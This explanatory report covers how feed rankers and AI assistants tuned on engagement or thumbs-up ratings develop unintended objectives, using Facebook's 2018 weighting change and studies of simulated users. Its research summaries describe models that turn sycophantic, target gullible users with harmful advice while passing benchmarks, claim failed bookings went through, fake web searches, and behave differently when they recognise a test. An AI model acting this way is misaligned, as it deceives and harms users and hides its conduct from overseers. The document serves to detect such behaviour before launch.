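# Detecting unintended objectives that deployed AI systems learn from millions of users

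## How a system in use comes to pursue something nobody specified

Developers keep changing social-media feeds and AI assistants such as ChatGPT after release, based on how users react. A social network's feed ranker is the program that chooses which posts a person sees and in what order. Developers of both kinds of system want people to come away better informed, get good advice, or think afterwards that their time was well spent, but these outcomes are hard to measure. So they tune the system on a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the outcome they care about, usually clicks, replies, minutes watched or thumbs-up ratings.

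Developers use proxies because a proxy mostly moves together with the thing it replaces. But people reply to posts that infuriate them as well as posts that help them, and they press thumbs-up on compliments as well as correct answers. A system tuned hard enough on replies or thumbs-up may drift towards infuriating or complimenting its users, though no one at the company wanted either. An emergent objective is an aim like this, which describes what a system's behaviour pushes towards although nobody set it. Emergent objectives are easy to miss because the metrics the company used to tune the system all go up.

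### How a feed ranker works

Facebook's feed once showed posts in chronological order, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Researchers still use a reverse-chronological feed, which puts the newest posts from followed accounts on top, as a baseline. Most large platforms have since moved to engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or linger.

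The procedure is short. The program gathers candidate posts. For each one, models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that this particular user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has picked, adds up the results, and sorts:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(repost) × P(repost) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish the weights its algorithm gave to likes, retweets and replies. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained them in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. In the version Twitter first released, a like counted as much as half a retweet and a reply as much as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and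 Politics. A reply that the post's author then answered counted as much as 75 retweets.

An example with invented probabilities shows the effect of such weights. Suppose a reader has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday picture and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. If a retweet counts as 1, a like counts as 0.5 and a reply as 27, so the picture scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.005, or 0.185. A post that insults the reader's home town has a 1 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.815. The program ranks the insult above the picture, with more than four times the score, although none of its code refers to insults.

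Reading the program would not reveal the preference either. Narayanan points out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the models learn how to rank from logs of what users did, and that Twitter kept even the weights outside the code because staff adjusted them so often. Scores also do not translate directly into reach. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their audience could have grown by more or less than that, depending on how readers reacted and how the ranker then responded.

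The template is still in use. X (2026), formerly Twitter, ranks its main feed with a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) adapted from its own Grok-1. Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes a feature that marks the short videos a viewer's friends have reacted to. Meta's engineers started from a ranking formula with several goals, added a term for the probability that a viewer engages with a video after seeing a friend's mark on it, and set tunable weights to balance social interaction against video engagement.

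### How an assistant learns from ratings

An assistant's developer changes what it writes, rather than how it sorts existing posts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. Engineers take a base model that has learned from a large body of text, train it further on examples of ideal answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

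Many of those signals are based on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. He also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

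Companies can also train models on ordinary users' reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This training signal is called a user-feedback reward. OpenAI added one to its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or praise users even when this misled them or went against their interests. Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases that models learn from preference data, and considers it persistent because it reflects human weaknesses that a company would not think to cover in its instructions to raters.

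Much like the designers of a feed formula, OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts: correctness, helpfulness, safety, and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour that training produces.

### Three loops, one inside another

An optimizer is any process, whether carried out by code or by a committee, that repeatedly changes a system to raise a chosen score. A typical product contains at least three optimizers, which operate on different timescales.

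Ranking is the fastest process. Each time a user opens the app, the program puts the highest-scoring items at the top of the feed. This changes the feed but not the models or weights. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is a single training step, in which the model writes a response, receives a score and changes slightly.

The company logs what users did with the feed they got and trains the next version of its ranking models on that log. Meta calls this a "continuous feedback loop". The log is a skewed record of taste because it holds reactions only to what the previous version placed where people would see it. Meta's engineers found a related problem. Videos that friends had liked sometimes ranked low because the models had no information on how close two people were, not because the videos were poor. Without that information, the models could not learn when such a video mattered.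 The engineers added it and also had the system deliberately fetch friends' videos, some of which would otherwise never have been considered for ranking, but few kinds of content get this help.

In the slowest loop, staff build a new version and run an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. Then they ship whichever version wins. OpenAI follows this pattern with its assistant. After offline evaluation, which scores a model on fixed prompts without live users, it tries the candidate on a small number of people and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If a team tries a hundred ideas and keeps the ones that increase replies, it ends up with a product optimized for replies, even if nobody wanted that and many of the ideas had a different purpose.

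A Facebook employee expressed some unease about this third process in a May 2018 internal presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", one of the documents that Cameron and colleagues released. The employee wrote that so many experiments and launches had shown the value of ranking that colleagues treated it as "an article of faith". Usage fell at once wherever Facebook switched ranking off. But the employee thought the experiments had missed a drawback. Because a good ranker hides posts from people users don't care about, users have no reason not to add those people as friends, and friend lists fill up with them. People then share less that is personal, and bad content has more connections through which to spread. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Whether or not the employee was right, a test comparing two feed versions over a few weeks would not detect such a change in what friendship on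 the site meant.

Because of this nesting, an engineer who cuts the weight on one signal doesn't change the training logs or the launch criterion. Either can bring the same posts back through another signal.

### What the term covers and what it leaves out

A bug makes a system fail to do what its designers specified. Suppose a programmer swaps two columns and the ranker counts complaints about a post as likes. Posts that anger people rise in the ranking, somebody finds the mistake, and the company loses nothing by fixing it. Code review doesn't catch an emergent objective, because the code is correct. Removing the objective also tends to lower the proxy, so finding one more often leads to an argument about whether to remove it than to a fix.

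In misuse, someone outside the company works out what the formula rewards and exploits it. In 2020 Facebook employees were complaining about posts that promised a discount code to anyone who commented "Yes", according to a news report carried by Canal Meio. The line between misuse and emergent objectives is not sharp. A publisher who writes angrier headlines because they spread more widely is mildly gaming the ranker, and is also part of how the ranker changes what people read. A workable test is whether the pattern would persist if everyone stopped trying to exploit the formula.

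The claim that a model has an internal goal is stronger than either. It means that the model represents some outcome internally and selects its outputs because they lead to that outcome. The term "emergent objective" does not imply this. The ranker in the worked example stores patterns about who replies to what, and it may contain nothing that corresponds to anger.

A ranker that predicts replies has no opinion about moral outrage, which is anger at a perceived moral wrong, expressed with blame or a call for punishment. Saying that it "seeks outrage" can still be useful. If the topic, country or election changes and the posts that rise are again the ones people are furious about, an observer can predict tomorrow's feed better from "seeks outrage" than from "predicts replies". Strictly, though, the ranker pushes towards replies, and outrage happens to be what a given population replies to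 at a given time. If users lost interest in outrage and started replying to crossword clues, the ranker would promote crossword clues.

An unnamed Facebook employee, quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*, reasoned that to the extent that problematic posts are more engaging than others, "ranking-by-engagement runs the risk of favoring the problematic". Testing whether the condition holds means measuring amplification, which is how much more often a kind of content appears in the ranked feed than in a stated baseline. It also helps to ask people for their stated preference, which is what they say they want as opposed to what their clicks suggest. The Twitter audit *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them.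 It is a separate and harder question whether an angry feed also increases affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

Much of this stays hidden until a system has a great many real users. "Population scale" is shorthand for the conditions that only so many real users create. These conditions include the presence of rare kinds of people. A behaviour that occurs with one user in a hundred thousand will almost certainly not appear among a few hundred testers, but at a billion users it reaches ten thousand people. Users also affect one another, so one person's angrier post changes what friends see and write. This also causes interference, in which one user's treatment changes another user's outcome and biases an ordinary A/B test. Finally, the system retrains repeatedly on users' feedback, so a tendency too slight to notice in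 one version can grow in later ones.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 ranking change is the best-documented case of an emergent objective in a feed, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large set of internal files. Hendrix (2021) reported in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* that Haugen's filings to the US securities regulator accused the company of "material misrepresentations and omissions". The filings therefore present one side of a dispute. Haugen's lawyers also gave redacted copies of the files to Congress, and a consortium of 17 news organizations obtained those copies.

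In late 2017, people on Facebook were liking, commenting and resharing less than before, Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an October 2021 CNN Business article based on the files. Facebook responded with a new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), and an internal note of 21 December 2017 describes how staff built it in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes and others a few extra comments to estimate how many more original posts people would go on to write.

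A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text 5, an RSVP to an event 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment qualified as significant if it had at least five different tokens, roughly five different words. The points were then multiplied by a factor for closeness, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Even between strangers, a comment of that length earned 9 points, whether it offered condolences or abuse. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the work looked quite limited, because the note mentioned no survey about the content of what people posted or commented.

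Haugen later criticized the same problem in a talk published as the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Frances Haugen* (2022). She said that Facebook knew people who get more reactions produce more content, and that no one stopped to ask whether the site would distribute different content once the ability to get a reaction became the measure of what is good. This is her recollection and opinion, but the experiments in the December note fit it well.

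Facebook gave "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" 5 points each, and a like 1 point. Before launch, one employee asked whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content. In the message, quoted in Canal Meio's report, the employee compared a post about buying a coffee with an invented headline about one political figure punching another. Colleagues replied that it was possible, and that the company was already working hard not to promote "engagement bait".

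The launch went well by the company's own measures. A research note from November 2019 described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, with increases in interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed. Staff quickly noticed where usage fell. By April 2018, three months after the launch, they had found that MSI was reducing Facebook's daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a feed mix with more video.

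Signs of the other problem built up more slowly. In November 2018 a researcher wrote a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?". Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't show that either caused the other, since bad news may attract both clicks and negative comments. But it does show that a publisher watching its own numbers would have learned to provoke readers, and the researcher warned that some would do so.

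Political parties in several European countries told Facebook that the change to its algorithm had altered politics "for the worse", according to a research note of 1 April 2019. They said engagement with positive posts and policy posts had collapsed, and they felt they had to put out far more negative material. The social-media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties described themselves as "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". The note is genuine, but it records the claims of people with a motive to blame Facebook for their own campaigns, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate with nothing to compare it against. The complaint still carries some weight because it came from parties with different politics and ran against their interest in looking dignified.

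Facebook did not stop counting the angry reaction until September 2020. A November 2019 study had found angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content than on other political and health posts. The next month, a researcher reported that an angry reaction counted four times as much as a like. The researcher found it ironic that Mark Zuckerberg had recommended the reaction to users as a way to show dislike, since using it could bring more of the same content. In January 2020 the company lowered the weight of all the emoji reactions. Asked why it had not lowered only the angry one, a researcher answered that Facebook was wary of judging the value of different emotions. Metz gives the angry reaction's last value before zero as 1.5 points, probably the result of that cut. In the July 2020 proposal, staff were still undecided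 between 0 and 0.5 for anger, and they asked the communications department whether one was more "externally defendable". Under the September overhaul, "love" and "care" counted 2, and "haha", "wow" and "sad" counted 1.

The weights and dates are the best-supported part of this account. They come from working documents, and two news reports that separately drew on the files agree on the starting and final values. Secondhand press summaries are less exact. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, relaying a Washington Post article, dates the fivefold weight to the launch of the emoji in 2016, but the employee who asked about it in late 2017 treated it as a plan. In the same Platformer piece, a former Facebook employee who had worked on harmful content warns that many of the files are posts and comment threads, often by people with no part in the decision, and that readers cannot tell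 who knew what because names and job titles are blacked out. That warning applies much less to a table of weights than to the comment from an employee who wrote that the April 2019 findings made their "heart cringe".

Facebook disputed the interpretation but not the numbers. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change" because the company had counted likes, comments and shares before. She said that considerable research lay behind it and that Facebook had run three tests at different strengths on a subset of users before launch. Another spokesperson said the goal was still to favour posts that prompt interaction between friends and family, and that the company kept refining the formula. Facebook also publicly blamed partisan divisions on history, according to the headline of Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Partisan division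 is certainly older than the News Feed, but the change may still have added to it. Facebook did test MSI before launch, and a trial on some of its users could show how much they would comment in the following weeks. But it could hardly show what a political party in Warsaw would be posting a year later, once everyone was on the new formula and the party had worked out what it rewarded.

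## What can be found before launch, and what cannot

Facebook tested its 2018 formula on live users before launch, but many pre-launch checks involve no live users. Offline evaluation, on fixed prompts or logged feeds, works well for finding failures that are common and come from the system alone, such as broken code or bad arithmetic. It can miss an emergent objective, which may show up in very few users' interactions or only after users start reacting to the new version.

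### Rare behaviour and small test sets

A team that runs 10,000 test prompts and sees no failures could still have a system that fails 0.03 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. For an assistant that holds a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.03 per cent means 300 bad conversations daily. Lowering the limit to one a day would take three million test prompts without a failure.

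Even that is optimistic, because the rule assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real use and that the grader recognizes failures. If a behaviour occurs only with a certain kind of user, and none of the prompts sound like that user, more prompts of the same sort won't reveal it.

Researchers can use a small test set to estimate the worst-case risk across a larger set of prompts. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it usually refuses may produce instructions for making a poison once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful answer for every test prompt and looked at the ten highest values. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest values rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers extended the line. When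 they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 harmful queries was enough to approximate the worst-case risk in the other 70 per cent. With both methods, researchers must name the behaviour first and assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones.

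OpenAI has tackled the resemblance problem by taking its prompts from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used the results to forecast each behaviour's prevalence, the share of conversations that would show it after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

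When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For disallowed content, where a comparison was possible, they were right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. They were less accurate at forecasting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would not change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the replay set-up and the live product, which they think better engineering could remove.

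Replays also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. When the researchers asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of every conventional test set as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real traffic. It labelled a similar share of replayed conversations as tests as it did of real traffic.

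Williams, Sheahan and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new behaviour at about 30 conversations per million. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. The replay also stops after a single reply. They found little benefit from simulating more turns, but every user message in the set was written to an older model, by someone whose habits that model had helped to form.

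### When a launch changes the data

A bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce problems in which deploying a model changes the data it is later used on. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed data distribution, but the paper replaces it with D(θ), the distribution that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. Each round of retraining fits a new model to the distribution that the previous model produced.

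An invented feed shows how far this can go. Let x be the share of posts in the feed that express moral outrage. After each round of retraining, the share becomes

x(next) = 0.02 + 0.8x

The 0.02 stands for outrage that would appear anyway. The 0.8 stands for the fraction that carries over from each round to the next, because angry posts draw replies, the ranker learns from the replies, and authors learn from their reach. The share starts at 2 per cent and rises to 3.6 per cent after one round, 4.9 after two, 5.9 after three and 9.1 after ten. It settles at 10 per cent, where 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.10.

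An offline evaluation on logged data measures only the 2 per cent. A live test that lasts one round measures 3.6 per cent, which could well be judged acceptable. Early measurements are also a poor guide to where the loop will end. If the carry-over were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the share after the first round would be almost the same, at 3.8 per cent, but the feed would settle at 20 per cent. With a carry-over of 1, the share would rise by two points every round without settling.

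Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if small changes to the model cause only small enough changes in the data, and if the measure of error is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point and no flat stretches. Without these conditions, it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when the feedback is strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find. Models that write text can also enter this kind of loop. According to the review *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining a generative model on its own output converges if that output makes up a small enough part of the new training data.

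A system can be stable without being good. The invented feed is stable at 10 per cent outrage. Retraining returns the same ranker, its predictions match what users do, and an alarm set to detect changes in the data doesn't go off. A stable model can also make larger errors than another available model. In a coin-tossing example in the 2020 paper, retraining settles on such a model because it never accounts for how a different model would have changed the coin.

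Real feedback loops change less smoothly than the formula predicts. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a week-long campaign promoted a narrow category of content, and users' engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The proposed explanation is that routine feedback had been too weak to change the recommender's policy, while the campaign produced enough new reactions to trigger an update. If so, a feed can stay the same for months and then change because of a promotion that nobody considered a change to the algorithm.

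People can also misjudge the direction of a feedback loop. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used data from online retail and music streaming to simulate recommenders that retrain periodically. As simulated users accepted more recommendations, each person's consumption could become more varied, while demand across the population often became more concentrated on popular items. In such cases, measuring only individual users' consumption would have shown an improvement in diversity.

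### Asking what would raise the score

Before running anything, a team can look for behaviours that would raise the system's score. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw a graph with nodes for the system's decision, its score, and the things in between, joined by arrows from causes to effects. The team looks for paths of arrows that run from the decision through another node to the score. The system may have an incentive to control any node on such a path, because changing that node could change the score. The 2019 definition of this incentive was too broad because it counted changes that the system had no means of bringing about. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) narrowed it to changes that the decision can cause.

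The posts a feed shows today affect what people click today. They also affect people's tastes next month, and therefore what they click then. Those later tastes can't affect a score that counts only today's clicks, but they do affect one that counts clicks over the coming month, so a feed scored that way can raise its score by changing users' tastes. The causal path is shorter for an assistant tuned on thumbs-up ratings, because its answer changes how users feel about their own plans, and that feeling changes the rating.

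Drawing a separate diagram for each optimizer is worthwhile. The diagram for a ranker trained on today's clicks may have no path through users' tastes next month, but the diagram for a company that chooses between rankers by comparing usage after two months does. The arrows must also show real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives two diagrams that imply the same statistics but different incentives, so a team cannot work out the right diagram from its logs.

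One remedy is to remove the path. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the term "delicate state" for things a designer doesn't want the system to manipulate, and proposes objectives under which the system earns no reward for changing them. That removes a reason to manipulate people, but the system may still change these things by accident. The diagram also doesn't show how large an incentive is, or whether the system will discover it during training.

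### How a change in training can uncover an incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads a system to improve its score by changing its users. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. They suspected that an ordinary change to the training method could lead the learner to act on this incentive, even if the scoring stayed the same.

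Their test is a small game that a program plays against its own previous move. In every round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating makes the next round a full point better. A program that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers train the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it means giving up reward now to change the program's own future circumstances.

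First they used ordinary training, adjusting a program's probability of defecting after each reward. The program learned to defect, which passed the test. Then, without changing the rewards, they added population-based training, in which many copies learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate had better rounds, so they scored higher and multiplied, and large populations often failed the test. Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs even without a population, because it treated rewards that coincided with a move as if the move had caused them.

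The researchers tried to fix this with "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so that a different learner benefits from its cooperation. Failures fell almost to the ordinary level, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The next experiment used a toy news recommender in which seeing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see come back less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both readers' interests and the mix of readers shifted faster. The audience typically ended up as a single type of reader. Context swapping did not help much here. The shifts were built into the toy world, so the experiment is not evidence that real news readers behave this way, but it shows that the training method can determine how much a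 system exploits such shifts.

The result is relevant to companies that ship whichever version wins an A/B test. If each version keeps its own users for two months, a version that makes its users more habitual benefits from those habits before anyone compares the results. This resembles the population-based set-up, although Krueger and colleagues did not study company launches.

### Rehearsing with simulated users

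In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting how a new recommender would affect people by learning a model of users from old logs and running the recommender on that model. They had no access to anyone's true preferences, so they tested the idea on artificial users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. They also designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged.

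Deciding which changes in taste are bad is awkward, and the researchers mostly avoided it. They scored the items users chose by the tastes those users had at the start, and again by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. If the items score poorly by both standards, the recommender has shifted users' tastes in a direction they would not otherwise have taken.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
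|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender easily wins on engagement alone. The other columns show that users had come to like things they would not have wanted before. These figures use the artificial users' true tastes. When Carroll and colleagues replaced those with estimates from a model trained on 7,500 logged histories, the recommenders' ranking stayed the same. But the manipulative recommender's combined score rose from 6.33 to 8.91, so the learned model overrated it. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded.

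Two people who later worked on OpenAI's replay method brought the idea to assistants. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle. The users wanted support for a harmful habit, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice, or answers to political questions.

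When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few cycles. It encouraged drug use and told users that failed bookings had gone through. In the more worrying experiment, only 2 per cent of the users in therapy-style chats were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice.

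Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and any difference disappeared when only 2 per cent of users were gameable. The benchmark prompts didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety training data improved the benchmark scores, but in the therapy setting it did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

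The researchers admit that their simulated feedback is unrealistic for most people, but their argument requires only that a small minority respond this way, which seems a safe assumption. The simulation is less convincing about how easily a model could recognize that minority. The users' descriptions gave strong hints, although the effect persisted when the researchers stopped telling the model that these users were gullible. The experiment suggests a practical check, in which testers ask the assistant the same question many times, change only what it knows about the user, and compare the answers.

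In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated audiences instead of individual customers. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people and picked the versions they preferred, and the researchers trained the two small models on those versions. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked new texts for harmful content.

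With that variant, Qwen's social-media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5 per cent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. The headline figure of a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation refers to this rise of about three posts in a hundred. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation. Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent, so both increases also occurred in a single model.

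El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that what the model learned from simulated customers also persuaded real ones, but not whether training on real customers would have produced as much misrepresentation.

### Simulating a platform

These simulated users do not talk to one another, but researchers have begun to build whole networks of language-model agents that do. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) attributes this partly to the fact that trials with real people are slow and expensive, and that platforms increasingly restrict access. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, which has more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city, and OASIS, which simulates X and Reddit with up to a million agents. OASIS reaches this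 scale partly by leaving many agents inactive and not calling a language model for every action.

Simulated social networks can produce familiar problems from simple rules. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), agents could only post, repost and follow one another. They still formed echo chambers, gave most of their attention to a small elite, and gave disproportionate influence to the politically extreme. The ranker may therefore not be the cause of every problem in a ranked feed.

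*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Each agent has an opinion between −1 and 1 and a degree of stubbornness. An agent writes a post, its neighbours read it, and each reader's language model determines whether the reader's opinion changes. Recommendations either added new connections between agents or showed posts to agents outside the author's circle. Both kinds increased the spread of opinions and their average distance from neutral, by up to 0.12 on measures that run from 0 to 1.

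Agents in this network don't remember earlier exchanges, never reshare or reply, and accept every suggested connection. More importantly for emergent objectives, the recommendation rules are fixed, so they don't learn from what the agents do. The simulation can therefore estimate the effects of a given rule, but it cannot reveal a new aim that a ranker would learn from its users.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

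Tests with simulated conversations are good at catching ordinary faults quickly. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company that tests its customer-service assistant on 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and has caught failed tool calls this way. But even if all 100 conversations pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, by the rule of three. Some tools in these tests return invented responses, so the tests don't cover the real systems behind those tools.

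Predicting human reactions is harder. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Simulated customers were too cooperative, supplied all their details at once, seldom pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, and rated it too generously. These biases are a serious weakness when testing for sycophancy, because the simulated user is itself an assistant trained to be agreeable.

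The errors go in different directions, so no simple correction will fix them. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States and found that the simulations underestimated an assistant's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) warns that social media agents built on safety-trained models often drift towards consensus where real users would keep arguing. By contrast, *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that agents given a person's past posts tended to amplify the most extreme or emotional parts. An artificial forum in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) was more toxic than the real forum it imitated, and its members returned to the same partners less often. Its creators had prompted the toxicity through the agents' personalities,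 so the forum provides little evidence that platform design causes toxicity.

Comparing two simulated conditions may not cancel out the errors common to both. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) explains that changing one detail of the prompt can also change what sort of person the language model simulates, so the two conditions end up with different users. Some simulations also exclude the behaviour of interest from the start. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models people as engaging only with content that matches their opinions, though it acknowledges that real people also engage with content that enrages them. Running that model therefore cannot reveal a feed that gains engagement by provoking outrage.

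Simulations are better at giving developers reason to suspect an unintended objective than at ruling one out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in simulations that a model can learn to single out vulnerable users, which gives developers good reason to look for this behavior in real products. Developers would have learned much less if the researchers had found nothing. In either case, the rate of the behavior in simulation would not be a sound estimate of the real rate.

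### Writing the list

The product of all this work is a list of suspected behaviours, written before launch. Each entry needs a reason why the behaviour would raise a score, because "the feed might be harmful" gives nobody anything to look for. An invented list for a company with both a feed and an assistant might begin like this:

| Suspected behaviour | How it would raise the score | Where to look |
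|---|---|---|
| The feed fills with outrage | Angry posts draw replies | The share of such posts after every retraining |
| The feed narrows people's tastes | Predictable users are easier to engage | Long-standing users, compared with their own earlier choices |
| The feed drives some users away | Those who remain are easier to predict | Who stops visiting, by type of user |
| The assistant encourages harmful plans | Some users reward approval | Identical questions from users with different histories |
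| The assistant conceals failed actions | Users rate what they can see | Tool records, compared with what the assistant told the user |
| The assistant invents persuasive details | Audiences prefer the more vivid version | Claims, compared with the source material |

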